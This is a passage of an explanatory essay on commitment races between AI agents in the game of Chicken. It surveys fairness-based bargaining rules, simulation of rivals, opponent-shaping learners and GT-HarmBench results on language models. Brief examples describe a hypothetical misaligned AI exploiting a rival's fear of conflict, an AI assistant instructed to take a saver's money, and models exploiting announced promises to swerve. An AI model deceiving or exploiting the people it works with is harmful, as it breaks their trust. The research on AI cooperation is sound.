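DiGiovanni argues that a policy of making fair demands and rejecting unfair ones in proportion to their unfairness solves the problem only if practically every agent powerful enough to matter adopts it, or if agents who don't adopt it choose their own policies as a best response to it. He finds neither assumption plausible. An agent, Alice, doesn't choose her policy as a best response to that of another agent, Bob, because that would let him exploit her, and she shouldn't be very confident that he will be more accommodating.

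Bob's refusal to respond need not be stupid, either. He may have judged that most drivers yield, bound himself on that basis, and then had the bad luck to meet Alice. *CLR's safe Pareto improvements research agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AIs, describes a case in which neither side can respond. Two AIs each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource, and each can check the other's commitment only after a delay, by which time both demands are fixed. Yudkowsky's rule would help only if at least one of them had bound its successor to the rule rather than to a demand.

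The most optimistic account of the problem is *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. The post argued that there is no real time pressure, because an AI that declines to simulate its rival can think for as long as it likes and so has no reason to commit while it is still foolish. It knows that its rival is probably doing the same, and that both will be stuck with what they choose, so it picks a demand close to an even split.

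The post also describes a way to limit the damage from small mistakes. Each side commits to a share of a pie and to a measured punishment if the other takes too much. Suppose both aim for 51%. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. If each ends up with *x*%, then *x* = 49 − 0.5 × (51 − *x*), which gives 47%. They waste 6% of the pie but avoid a war. The extra punishment deters gambling. Without it, a side could claim 70% at no risk, since at worst it would be cut back to 49%.

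In a note dated 13 April 2025, the author put the chance that the solution works at 75%, because an AI might accidentally imagine its rival accurately enough to be influenced by it. Three days later, the author reported a possibly fatal flaw. Suppose Alice adds an exception to her policy and yields to anyone who committed irrevocably to not yielding *before* realising that she would make such an exception. This saves her from pointless crashes, and it shouldn't encourage more agents to commit, since it excludes anyone the exception influenced. But if all sensible agents make this exception, an agent can win by committing before it realises that they would, so agents again have a reason to race.

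The author still thought the scheme could stop a small overlap between demands from turning into a disaster. A reader of the post suggested a more general defence of refusal. When Alice refuses to yield to a rock, she is punishing whoever decided to become one. If bullies routinely disguised themselves as rocks, she would have good reason to suspect all rocks, and the disguise would stop working. The author found this more convincing than the original argument, but noted that Alice's refusal can discourage Bob only if he had some idea, when he bound himself, of how she would respond. He may have been too simple to predict her, though he might still have grasped the simpler rules behind her decision. The defence therefore depends on how much very early, ignorant decision-makers can foresee.

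### Different ideas of fairness

Yudkowsky's rule requires a figure for what is fair but doesn't supply one. In an earlier version, published in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), he assumed that each agent had such a figure. He advised accepting an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would have under the fair one.

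In Yudkowsky's example, two players, Alice and Bob, can read each other's code and will play four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They get 12 points each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they always defect. Bob offers to cooperate in three rounds and defect in one while Alice always cooperates, which would give her 9 and him 14. Yudkowsky says she should refuse, even though 9 is more than 8, because otherwise anyone who can read her code will offer her only this deal. But if Bob honestly thinks a fair result would be 11 for her and 13 for him, she can safely accept a deal that gives her 10 and him 11. Both still get more than 8, and he gets less than the 12 he would have had under her idea of fairness, so she hasn't rewarded him for disagreeing.

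To find such a deal, each player lists fallback offers, starting with the one it considers fair. Each later offer is worse for both players, and especially for the player making it. Unless the players have very different ideas of fairness, the two lists should have an offer in common. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) formalizes the idea by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes that it doesn't consider exploitative.

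Stuart Armstrong proposed a less wasteful version in which each player gets what the other thinks it deserves. Alice would get 11 and Bob 12, which is better for both. Another reader objected that a player's claim would then affect only the other player's payoff, so players could be greedy or spiteful without reducing their own payoffs. Some waste seems necessary to discourage dishonest claims.

The more Alice and Bob disagree about what is fair, the more they waste, even though neither is bluffing or trying to exploit the other. If each believes that they deserve $6 of the $10, Alice thinks that Bob should get $4. She accepts his demand for $6 with a probability just below 4/6, so about a third of their deals collapse. In Chicken, if each believes that custom gives them the right of way, Alice thinks that Bob should get −1. To keep his average payoff below that after he has committed, she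 has to go straight more than two times in 11, which doubles the chance of a crash to about 18%.

An agent may also refuse a procedure that makes disagreement less harmful. DiGiovanni imagines a misaligned AI called Clippy bargaining with a well-meaning one called Friendly. Clippy is confident that Friendly will back down if the alternative is a ruinous conflict. If both adopt the fallback lists, Friendly no longer has to fear that conflict and may demand more, so Clippy declines. Friendly could promise not to demand more, but Clippy would then need to verify what Friendly would have demanded if Clippy had declined, which may be harder than verifying an ordinary commitment.

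Soto suggests that a rival might punish Alice for having the wrong idea of fairness. The rival treats her worse the further her figure is from his, which gives her an incentive to adopt his. She is using the same reasoning on him. Yudkowsky answers that competent agents wouldn't play a game whose prize goes to whoever reasons one level above the other, and wouldn't reward anyone for trying. Soto thinks this is itself an idea of fairness, and asks why most superintelligences should share it.

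DiGiovanni gives two reasons to expect some overlap. He notes that fair demands are less risky than aggressive ones, because more kinds of agents will accept them, and that evolution tends to favour a taste for symmetrical divisions. He expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, but he objects to the stronger claim that they are bound to.

### Whether general ability is enough

Part of Yudkowsky's confidence comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma. He has said he developed his first decision theory because he doubted that two perfectly rational beings who understood each other would have to defect, and he recommends the same doubt about commitment races. DiGiovanni thinks the comparison is misleading. Both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma would be happy to settle on mutual cooperation and only need a way to get there, which better technology might provide. In Chicken, the drivers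 want different outcomes, so each is an obstacle to the other.

He therefore doubts that skill at solving problems alone, or at cooperating towards an agreed goal, will carry over to commitment races. A young AI might be excellent at both yet have thought little about bargaining with a rival that is trying to outmanoeuvre it. It could also become powerful enough to enter high-stakes negotiations well before it was wise enough to handle them. Even two AIs that accepted the same decision theory might apply it differently, because they could describe the situation differently or notice different evidence.

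Soto adds that some tasks don't get easier as everyone becomes more intelligent. A sufficiently strong AI will beat a human at Go because the human's skill is a fixed target, but beating a copy of itself stays hard because the copy improves at the same rate. Soto thinks reaching an efficient bargain is closer to playing the copy, since smarter agents can find more reliable ways to cooperate but also cleverer ways to grab a larger share. He thinks it less likely than not that most superintelligences will coordinate easily without falling into commitment races.

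Yudkowsky's proposal also remains unfinished as a theory. When another participant in the original exchange said he didn't know how to turn the Ultimatum Game example into a general decision theory, Yudkowsky agreed there was a structural problem he couldn't resolve. He said he had been describing properties a solution should have, and did not claim he could derive one from first principles.

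## When greater capability makes one player or both worse off

An ability that helps one driver in Chicken may hurt both drivers if both have it. Skill at committing is the easiest case to analyze because a single number can represent it.

### Skill at committing

Suppose an attempt to commit succeeds with probability *q*. Success means that the driver can no longer swerve and the other driver can see this. (In the race described earlier, *q* is 1.) Alice and Bob decide at the same time whether to try. A driver who hasn't committed swerves on seeing that the other has. We again assume that both swerve if neither has committed.

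If only Alice can try, she gets 1 with probability *q* and 0 otherwise, so her expected payoff is *q* and Bob's is −*q*. Any improvement in her skill raises her expected payoff and lowers Bob's by the same amount.

If both try, there are four possible results:

| Result | Probability | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both commit | *q*² | −10 | −10 |
| Only Alice commits | *q*(1 − *q*) | 1 | −1 |
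| Only Bob commits | *q*(1 − *q*) | −1 | 1 |
| Neither commits | (1 − *q*)² | 0 | 0 |

The second and third rows cancel out, so each driver expects −10*q*². The choice between trying and waiting is then this game:

| | Bob waits | Bob tries |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice waits** | 0, 0 | −*q*, *q* |
| **Alice tries** | *q*, −*q* | −10*q*², −10*q*² |

If Bob waits, Alice gains *q* by trying. If Bob tries, she gets −10*q*² by trying and −*q* by waiting, so trying is better when *q* is below 0.1. Below that point, trying is dominant, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other driver does. Both try, and both get less than the 0 they would have had if neither could commit. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the drivers' expected losses grow as their skill improves, from 0.025 each when attempts succeed 5% of the time to 0.1 each when they succeed 10% of the time.

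Above 0.1, the game turns back into Chicken. There is an equilibrium in which Alice tries and Bob waits, and another with the roles reversed. In the symmetric equilibrium, each driver tries with the same probability *t*. Alice expects:

- from waiting, −*tq*
- from trying, (1 − *t*)*q* − 10*tq*²

These are equal when *t* = 1/(10*q*). Drivers whose attempts succeed 20% of the time try half the time, and drivers whose attempts always succeed try 10% of the time. In both cases, each driver is committed 10% of the time, they crash 1% of the time, and each has an expected payoff of −0.1. Extra skill doesn't change these results because more skilled drivers try less often.

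That holds only if each driver allows for the other's attempt. Drivers who try every time, as they might if each took it for granted that the other would yield, keep getting worse results:

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Each driver's payoff, allowing for the rival | Each driver's payoff, always trying | Chance of a crash, always trying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.025 | −0.025 | 0.25% |
| 10% | −0.1 | −0.1 | 1% |
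| 20% | −0.1 | −0.4 | 4% |
| 50% | −0.1 | −2.5 | 25% |
| 100% | −0.1 | −10 | 100% |

A worse crash widens the gap in payoffs between drivers who allow for each other and drivers who always try. If the crash payoff is −*C*, trying stops being dominant at *q* = 1/*C*, and drivers who allow for each other have an expected payoff of at least −1/*C*. With a crash payoff of −1,000, they lose at most 0.001 each on average, while drivers who always try and always succeed lose 1,000 each.

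If two uncommitted drivers play the mixed equilibrium instead of both swerving, the threshold rises from 0.1 to about 0.109. Above it, each driver's expected payoff is about −0.2, compared with −0.1 if neither could commit.

### When one driver improves first

Drivers may also differ in skill. Suppose Alice's attempts succeed with probability *a* and Bob's with probability *b*. She expects *a* − *b* − 10*ab* if both try and −*b* if only he tries. So trying is worthwhile for her when *b* is below 0.1, regardless of her own skill.

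Suppose Alice and Bob each have a 5% chance of succeeding when they try to commit. Both try, and each expects −0.025. Alice then improves to 50%. She still tries, because Bob's attempts rarely succeed, but he now does better by waiting. She expects 0.5 and he expects −0.5. If Bob also improves to 50% and they settle into the symmetric equilibrium, each expects −0.1. Each gained by improving, but both end up worse off than when they were both at 5%.

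Commitments that bind more reliably don't always make outcomes worse. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* analyses negotiations in which players declare, before each round of voting, that they will reject any proposal giving them less than some share. Each declaration binds with a fixed probability. If everyone must agree, an inefficient equilibrium always exists, and efficient ones exist only if declarations are likely enough to bind and there are few enough players. Under majority rule, every equilibrium is efficient. The result in Chicken depends on each of the two drivers being able to cause a crash alone by refusing to yield to a committed rival.

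### Skill at prediction

Now suppose that nobody can throw out a steering wheel, but Alice can foresee exactly what Bob will do. Bob knows this, and knows that she will choose her best response. He goes straight, because she will then swerve and he will get 1. If he swerved, she would go straight and he would get −1.

Alice's foresight lowers her payoff from −0.1 in the mixed equilibrium to −1, so she is worse off by the selfish measure. The pair is better off by the collective measure, because a driver who always foresees the other's move never crashes, and the sum of their payoffs rises from −0.2 to 0.

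In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) studied this kind of prediction in general. They had AI agents in mind, because someone with an agent's source code might be able to run it and see what it will do. In their model, one player can give up some of its payoff to learn the other's exact move before choosing its own. A player that does this always plays a best response to that move.

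Kovařík and colleagues found that if simulation is subsidised, so that the simulator gains a little by simulating, it always simulates. The simulated player is then in the position of someone who moves first and can't take the move back. In Chicken, this leaves only the equilibrium in which the simulated player wins. They describe this as bad, neutral or good news for the simulator, depending on which equilibrium the players would otherwise have reached. The good case arises in games where the mixed equilibrium is worse for both players than either of the others. With the payoffs used here, the simulator gets −0.1 in the mixed equilibrium and −1 if it yields while the other player wins, so it loses out unless it was going to yield anyway.

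Bob can safely exploit Alice only if he is sure that she will look. Suppose that looking reduces her payoff by 0.09. If she were certain that Bob would go straight, she could swerve without looking, so always looking is no longer an equilibrium. The two ordinary equilibria without randomising remain. In a third, Alice looks nine times in 11 and otherwise goes straight without looking, while Bob goes straight one time in 100. Bob can't safely exploit Alice here because she might not be looking. She expects 0.89 and he expects −1.

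A player can do worse with fairly accurate forecasts than with either less accurate or perfect ones. Suppose Alice forecasts Bob's move with a known accuracy and always acts on her forecast. At 80% accuracy, going straight is too dangerous for Bob, so he swerves and her expected payoff is 0.8. At 90%, he goes straight, she fails to swerve one time in ten, and her expected payoff is −1.9. At 100%, he still goes straight, but she always swerves and gets −1. At 90% accuracy, if Alice worked out what Bob was doing, she would ignore her forecasts and swerve every time, but she would get only −1.

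If both drivers correctly foresee each other's moves and best-respond, exactly one of them swerves, so they never crash. But foresight doesn't determine which one swerves. It is also unclear how Alice could finish simulating Bob while he was simulating her. Kovařík and colleagues avoid this problem by letting only one player simulate the other.

### Where prediction helps

Being predictable, or being able to predict, has quite different effects in other games. Kovařík and colleagues describe a saver with $100,000 who is considering an AI assistant from a company called Bobble. If Bobble is honest, the two make a $50,000 profit and split it evenly. But Bobble could instruct the AI to take all $150,000, so the saver stays away.

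Suppose the saver can pay $7,000 to have a programmer test the AI. In one equilibrium, Bobble cheats 7% of the time, and the saver tests the AI five times in six and otherwise trusts it blindly. The saver's expected gain is $16,250 and the company's is $25,000, whereas both would gain nothing without the option to test. Kovařík and colleagues prove that cheap enough simulation can make both players better off in a class of games where the only obstacle to cooperation is that one player can't trust the other.

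In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, simulation can only help the simulator. For example, someone trying to guess a number that an opponent has picked benefits from seeing it first.

Chicken lies between these cases. The players have a common interest in avoiding the crash, which prediction serves, and opposed interests in who yields, where prediction helps whoever is predicted. The same pattern appears in a small game that Kovařík and colleagues use to show that even free, voluntary simulation can hurt the simulator:

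| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The column player prefers Left whatever the row player does, so the row player chooses Down and gets 2. If the row player is sure to foresee the column player's move, the column player chooses Right instead. The row player's best response is then Up, which gives it 1 and the column player 2.

Prediction can also hurt both players. In another of their examples, two people can found a company and make 100 each, but the second would keep the profits in a password-protected account. If the first can simulate the second, the first can learn the password and steal the money. The second foresees this and refuses to join, so neither makes the 100.

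The model assumes perfect simulation, a player who can't tell whether it is being simulated, and a simulator who always best-responds. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that this last assumption limits how widely their results apply. In Chicken, foresight hurts Alice only because of this assumption, which lets Bob count on her to swerve when she foresees him going straight. If she were instead known to go straight slightly more than one time in 11 in that situation, as Yudkowsky would recommend, Bob would gain nothing by going straight.

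### Why a sole leader doesn't lose

In game theory, a Stackelberg leader is a player who commits first and whose commitment the other player, the follower, observes. The term is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who argued that a firm competing with one rival would profit from being able to commit to how much it would produce.

von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved that leading is advantageous in a broad class of two-player games. The payoffs a leader can get in equilibrium are at least as high, as a set, as those it could get in the Nash equilibria of the game played simultaneously. The same holds for correlated equilibria, in which the players may also act on signals from a shared source, such as a traffic light.

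Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024) explain part of the reason in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*. The leader can always commit to the strategy it would play in its favourite Nash equilibrium. The follower's strategy in that equilibrium is already a best response, so the leader gets at least its equilibrium payoff, provided that an indifferent follower chooses what the leader prefers.

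This argument requires that the leader can commit to a randomised strategy. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. A player who visibly commits to heads always loses, while one who commits to tossing a fair coin breaks even, as in the Nash equilibrium. In Chicken, Alice doesn't need to randomise. If she is likely enough to go straight, Bob swerves, and her expected payoff then equals her probability of going straight, so she does best by going straight with certainty.

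Committing lets Alice pick her favourite among outcomes that were already stable. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games (2016)* shows that in two-player games without certain ties, if the best commitment involves no randomising, then it and the follower's best response form a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

This is consistent with the finding that foresight can hurt, because the theorem's guarantee covers only the leader, and the predictor is the follower. The theorem also doesn't apply to a commitment race, because both drivers act as leaders. Von Stengel and Zamir also found that most of their conclusions fail with three or more players.

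### Learners that both expect to lead

AI researchers have built programs that fall into this trap, though no one intended them to race. A simple learning program plays a game repeatedly, adjusting its strategy to increase its own reward while treating the other player's strategy as fixed. A more sophisticated kind, an opponent-shaping program, predicts how the other player will adjust and chooses its own strategy to steer that adjustment. One such method, LOLA, became known for learning to reciprocate cooperation when it played a copy of itself in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

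*The Danger Of Arrogance* (Levi, Lu and colleagues, 2024) showed that several of these methods approximate the strategy of a Stackelberg leader, which is the one that would earn a player the most if the other player responded as well as possible. The methods differ mainly in how they estimate that response. Some simulate a single step of the other player's learning, and another simulates many.

In some games, both players can reason this way without harm. In the Stag Hunt, both leaders choose the stag, because each does best if the other joins the hunt. Levi and colleagues found that simple learners often chose hares, while a new method they built on the same principle consistently reached the better outcome when it played itself.

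In Chicken, each program concludes that it should go straight because the other will swerve, so they crash. Levi and colleagues use the payoffs in the table at the start, except that each driver gets −100 in a crash. A driver that expected 1 therefore gets 101 less than it expected, and they call this difference its "arrogance penalty". With a crash payoff of −10, the penalty would be 11. They call a game *non-coincidental* if two players who both use their Stackelberg strategies are not in a Nash equilibrium, and Chicken is the standard example.

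In experiments with Chicken, a version of LOLA, the more sophisticated method, got the best possible result against a simple learner but crashed when it played a copy of itself.

Their remedy is to change what each program maximises. Each still assumes that the other will best-respond selfishly, but chooses the strategy that gives the best result on some measure of joint welfare. One such measure, egalitarian welfare, is the payoff of whichever player does worse. They call the resulting pair of strategies a *welfare equilibrium*.

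Suppose Alice goes straight with probability *p*. With the payoffs used here, if *p* is below 0.1, Bob responds by going straight and she gets −1 or less. If *p* is above 0.1, he swerves and gets −*p*. The worse-off driver's payoff is therefore highest when *p* is just above 0.1. If both drivers reason this way, they arrive at the mixed equilibrium and expect about −0.1 each instead of −10. They don't both simply swerve, because each assumes the other would take advantage by going straight.

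Levi and colleagues report these results for two versions of the game:

| Crash payoff | Each driver's payoff if both act as leaders | Chance of swerving in the egalitarian solution | Each driver's payoff in the egalitarian solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | −100 | 98.9% | −0.011 |
| −3 | −3 | 66.6% | −0.334 |

The remedy recovers less when the crash is mild, because drivers then have to risk crashing more often to stop each other from going straight.

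It also protects a driver less if the other doesn't adopt it. With a crash payoff of −10, an egalitarian driver who meets one who always goes straight expects about −1.9, which is still much better than the −10 it would get by going straight too. The driver who always goes straight gets only about −0.1.

No single measure of welfare works in every game. In Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. Both concerts give the worse-off person the same payoff, so the egalitarian measure ranks them equally. Minimising the difference between the two people's payoffs works better there and gives each about 0.67. But in another game, minimising the difference gives both players 0, while the egalitarian measure gives them 2 and 3.

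Levi and colleagues therefore had programs learn which measure to use. Each program tried selfish, egalitarian and equalising measures over several rounds of training, and favoured whichever had earned it the highest individual reward. In Chicken, the programs learned to use the selfish measure against simple learners and still got the best possible result. When they played copies of themselves, they dropped that measure and stopped crashing into each other.

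In a different game, called Tandem, each player does better by giving up the selfish measure whatever the other does, so a selfish player doesn't even need to know whom it is facing. Two players who use the selfish measure get −30 each. If only one uses it, that player gets −6.24 and the other gets −11.24. If neither does, both get 0.

These programs could learn from crashes because the experiment reset their strategies after each round and let them try another measure. An agent that makes one irrevocable commitment in a real conflict gets no second round. The method also needs a reasonable list of measures to choose from, and comparing two players' payoffs requires a common scale. Levi and colleagues suggest dividing by the arrogance penalty, but this requires working out each player's Stackelberg strategy first.

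### Individual and collective capability

A program that plays brilliantly against simple opponents and crashes into its own copy is hard to rank on a single scale. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, separate several abilities that such a scale would combine. In their model, each person, called a principal, delegates all decisions to an AI agent, and the agents play a game on their principals' behalf. Four things determine how well the principals do:

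- **Individual alignment** is how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's.
- **Individual capability** is how well an agent responds to what the others are doing.
- **Collective alignment** is how similar the agents' preferences are to each other.
- **Collective capability** is how well the agents avoid the losses that their selfish incentives would otherwise cause.

To measure an agent's individual capability, Sourbut and colleagues hold the other agents' strategies fixed and find the best and worst payoffs the agent could get. The agent's score is where its actual payoff falls on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. If Bob goes straight, Alice gets −1 for swerving, which scores 1, and −10 for going straight, which scores 0. Two drivers who crash therefore both score 0, no matter how cleverly they committed to going straight.

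Sourbut and colleagues measure collective capability using the agents' average payoff. In Chicken, two individually perfect drivers average −0.1 in the worst Nash equilibrium and 0 at best, and their collective capability is the share of this gap that they close. Closing it through norms, communication or commitments counts equally. A driver who wins by visibly throwing out the steering wheel therefore helps the pair to a perfect score, even though the other driver loses.

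They prove a limit on how much the principals can lose. If each agent shares its principal's preferences exactly, on the same scale, the average loss compared with the best possible outcome is at most:

(*w*₀ − *w*ₑ) + (1 − *CC*)(*w*\* − *w*₀)

Here *w*\* is the best possible average payoff, *w*₀ is the average payoff in the worst Nash equilibrium, *w*ₑ is the worst average payoff that agents with the given individual capabilities could reach, and *CC* is collective capability. The first term is the payoff lost to individual mistakes, and the second is the payoff lost to failing to cooperate. For two individually perfect drivers in Chicken, the first term is zero and the second is at most 0.1.

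In other games, the second term can be very large. Sourbut and colleagues show that two perfectly aligned, individually perfect agents can lose almost everything in a game with only one equilibrium. This game can be a Prisoner's Dilemma. They also show that in some games, very small individual mistakes can move the agents from the ideal outcome to nearly the worst one.

By their definition, making every agent individually more capable can never lower the average payoff that the group is guaranteed, since it only rules out bad play. The definition holds the game fixed, but better means of commitment change the game, so Alice and Bob could lose more as their attempts to commit became more reliable. As *q* rises from 0 to 0.1, both drivers always respond perfectly, but their best choices lead to worse and worse outcomes.

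Sourbut and colleagues considered measuring an agent's capability by the number of strategies available to it. They rejected this partly because having fewer strategies can help an agent, for example by forcing an opponent to back down. An agent commits by removing its own options, so a measure of how well it chooses among its options leaves out its skill at committing.

They also tested their measures on randomly generated games with about ten outcomes each. The principals' average payoff rose with each of the four measures, and alignment mattered more than capability. These results are averages over many kinds of games, so they don't show whether the relationship holds in Chicken.

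Capability was much harder than alignment to estimate from observed behaviour. Observing agents only on their own gives no evidence of how well they would do together, and observing them only together may not show how well each would do alone. A model's scores on solo tests are therefore weak evidence of how two copies of it would play Chicken.

### Which skills hurt whom

The table gives expected payoffs with a crash payoff of −10. An arrow shows how a payoff changes as the skill grows, and a single number is the payoff once the players have the skill.

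| Skill that grows | Who has it | Condition | Alice | Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committing | Alice | Bob cannot commit | 0 → *q* | 0 → −*q* | 0 |
| Committing, *q* from 0 to 0.1 | Both | Both try, since trying is dominant | 0 → −0.1 | 0 → −0.1 | 0 → −0.2 |
| Committing, *q* from 0.1 to 1 | Both | Each allows for the other's attempt, in the symmetric equilibrium | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
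| Committing, *q* from 0.1 to 1 | Both | Each always tries | −0.1 → −10 | −0.1 → −10 | −0.2 → −20 |
| Predicting the other's move | Alice | Bob knows she will look and best-respond | −0.1 → −1 | −0.1 → 1 | −0.2 → 0 |
| Predicting the other's move | Both | Both predict correctly and best-respond | 1 or −1 | −1 or 1 | 0 |
| Steering the other's learning | Alice | Bob is a simple learner | 1 | −1 | 0 |
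| Steering the other's learning | Both | Each assumes the other will yield | −10 | −10 | −20 |
| Responding well to the other's strategy | Both | The game itself stays the same | Can rise or fall | Can rise or fall | Guaranteed minimum never falls |

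## How language models play Chicken and handle threats

The drivers in the earlier sections calculate their expected payoffs and act on them. Language models learned from human writing, so they may swerve or stand firm for different reasons. Researchers have good evidence about how often models swerve when nobody has committed, but much less about how models respond to a rival who has committed.

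### Turning AI risks into games

*GT-HarmBench* contains 1,535 scenarios, of which 379 are games of Chicken. The researchers started with 1,612 entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks from AI. They had GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, pick out the 604 risks that involve several parties making strategic choices and match each to any of six games that fitted it. GPT-5.1 then wrote a story for each match and graded the stories for realism and fit with the game. About 85% passed. The figures here come from the latest version of the benchmark, which has an overall score of 61%. An earlier version had 2,009 scenarios and an overall score of 62%.

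Each story has two versions, one for each player. In one story, the security chief of a payment company discovers that someone has altered a ledger shared with a rival network. The chief and the rival's security chief must each decide whether to report it. The text describes how good or bad each outcome would be but never mentions payoffs or game theory. GPT-5.1 also gave each outcome a payoff between −10 and 10 for scoring. In all but one of the Chicken scenarios, these payoffs are in the right order for Chicken.

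The researchers gave both versions to the same model separately and combined its two answers. They call this self-play, though they don't tell the model in the prompt that it faces a copy of itself. The model also advises the person in the story, so its answers may differ from what it would do if it were acting for itself.

The 15 models come from seven developers. The oldest is GPT-4o, from May 2024, and the newest date from December 2025. Providers have already withdrawn two of them, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models may behave differently.

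### Three ways to score an outcome

*GT-HarmBench* scores outcomes on three measures of welfare:

- **Utilitarian welfare** is the sum of the two payoffs, which is the collective outcome used so far.
- **Rawlsian welfare** is the worse-off player's payoff, called egalitarian welfare in the previous section.
- **Nash social welfare** is the product of the two players' gains over the lowest payoff each could get.

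A model's accuracy is the share of scenarios in which its two answers produce the best outcome on the chosen measure of welfare. The measures disagree only in Chicken. With the standard payoffs, the drivers' total is 0 whether one or both swerve, so utilitarian welfare ranks these outcomes equally. Rawlsian welfare, which is the lower of the two payoffs, favours both swerving, by 0 to −1. Nash social welfare, which multiplies the drivers' gains over a crash, also favours both swerving, but only by 100 (10 × 10) to 99 (11 × 9).

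A third of the Chicken scenarios have the same tie, and in another 6% the total is higher if only one side swerves. Utilitarian accuracy in Chicken therefore depends heavily on the exact payoffs GPT-5.1 chose. Counting how often both sides swerved gives a clearer measure.

### How often the models swerved

Both sides swerved in 77% of Chicken scenarios on average, while both cooperated in only 47% of Prisoner's Dilemmas. The last column covers all Chicken results outside the other two outcomes, including some answers that the researchers couldn't interpret, especially for Qwen3 30B.

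| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma: both cooperate | Chicken: both swerve | Chicken: one yields | Chicken: crash or no usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 97% | 1% | 2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 97% | 3% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 95% | 2% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 94% | 4% | 2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44% | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 66% | 92% | 3% | 5% |
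| GPT-4o | 79% | 91% | 8% | 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | 79% | 17% | 4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77% | 68% | 17% | 15% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 49% | 59% | 25% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 40% | 39% | 21% |
| Qwen3 30B | 13% | 36% | 27% | 37% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27% | 27% | 31% | 42% |
| **Average** | **47%** | **77%** | **13%** | **10%** |

A model can swerve in Chicken without being generally cooperative. With DeepSeek V3.2 on both sides, the players almost never both cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but they both swerved in 93% of Chicken scenarios. They probably swerved to avoid the crash. When the researchers classified the written reasoning of four models, they found that the models mentioned preventing a catastrophe more often in Chicken than in any other game.

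Nine of the 15 models swerved more than 90% of the time. This is not equilibrium play, because with the standard payoffs, going straight is the better choice against anyone who swerves that often. The models did well because they played against copies of themselves, which were equally cautious. A rival who knew their habits could go straight without first committing to it, for example by throwing out the steering wheel.

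The researchers also paired one model's answers with another's. In these pairings, the more aggressive models did better on the utilitarian measure in Chicken because their opponents swerved more often. Qwen3 8B scored 19 percentage points higher and Grok 4.1 Fast 10 points higher, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 8 points lower.

These habits are fairly stable. The researchers ran 278 scenarios from all six games five more times on the 13 models still available, and 92% of the answers matched the most common one for that model and scenario. There was also little sign that models behaved well because they had noticed they were being tested. An AI judge found evidence of this in only one of 478 samples of reasoning about Chicken.

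### Stories, numbers and the order of options

Models became more selfish when the stories included numerical payoffs. Across Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, utilitarian accuracy fell by 10.6 points on average, and the share of outcomes that were Nash equilibria rose by 7.7 points. Utilitarian accuracy fell by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 family and a few others, but it barely changed for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, and it rose for Grok 4.1 Fast.

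Results for the two games diverged when the researchers removed the story and showed only a table of payoffs for "Action A" and "Action B". In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation fell from about 50% to 3% for the 14 models in this test, and Claude Opus 4.5 went from 98% to zero. In Chicken, average utilitarian accuracy rose by 2 points, and Grok 4.1 Fast improved from 54% to 92%. Only the small Llama 3.2 3B did much worse, falling from 71% to 24%.

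Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma therefore seems to depend on a story that gives a reason to care about other people. But most models avoid the crash in Chicken even when the game is presented only as numbers, so their caution is less likely to be just a response to alarming details in a story about AI risk.

The order of the options also affected some choices. In the Coordination game, where players only have to choose the same option, accuracy fell by 10.5 points when the researchers listed the options in random order. Some models had evidently been matching each other by picking whichever option came first. The researchers tested order only in that game, but the same habit would be much more dangerous in Chicken if "go straight" came first for both drivers.

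### When a promise to swerve causes a crash

The researchers then tried to improve outcomes by adding a sentence or two to the prompt. They tested five interventions, each in four wordings, on six of the models:

- The other side sends a message about what it intends to do.
- The other side signs a binding contract to do it.
- A trusted mediator recommends an action to each side.
- Both sides sign an agreement with penalties for breaking it.
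- The other side offers a payment for cooperating.

All five raised overall utilitarian accuracy across the six games. The mediator added the most, 31 points over a baseline of 62%, and the contract added the least, 3 points.

In Chicken, the share of scenarios ending in a crash rose from 6% to 26% with messages and to 38% with contracts. Each side's prompt usually said that the other would swerve, because the researchers filled in the action that Nash social welfare recommends. Many models responded by going straight. With contracts, at least 38% of answers were to go straight, since a crash requires both sides to do so. If the two answers in each pair were independent, the share was about 62%.

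The crashes are partly a product of the experiment, because nothing enforced the contract that supposedly bound each side to swerve. If Bob had really been unable to go straight, Alice would have won and nobody would have crashed. The individual answers are still informative, because a selfish player should go straight on learning that the other must swerve. Contracts also had a larger effect than messages, as expected if models consider contracts more reliable.

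Well-meant commitments may cause a crash if both agents announce that they will be cautious and each takes advantage of the other's announcement. A mediator avoids this by telling each agent what to do rather than what the other will do.

### Skill at the game and willingness to swerve

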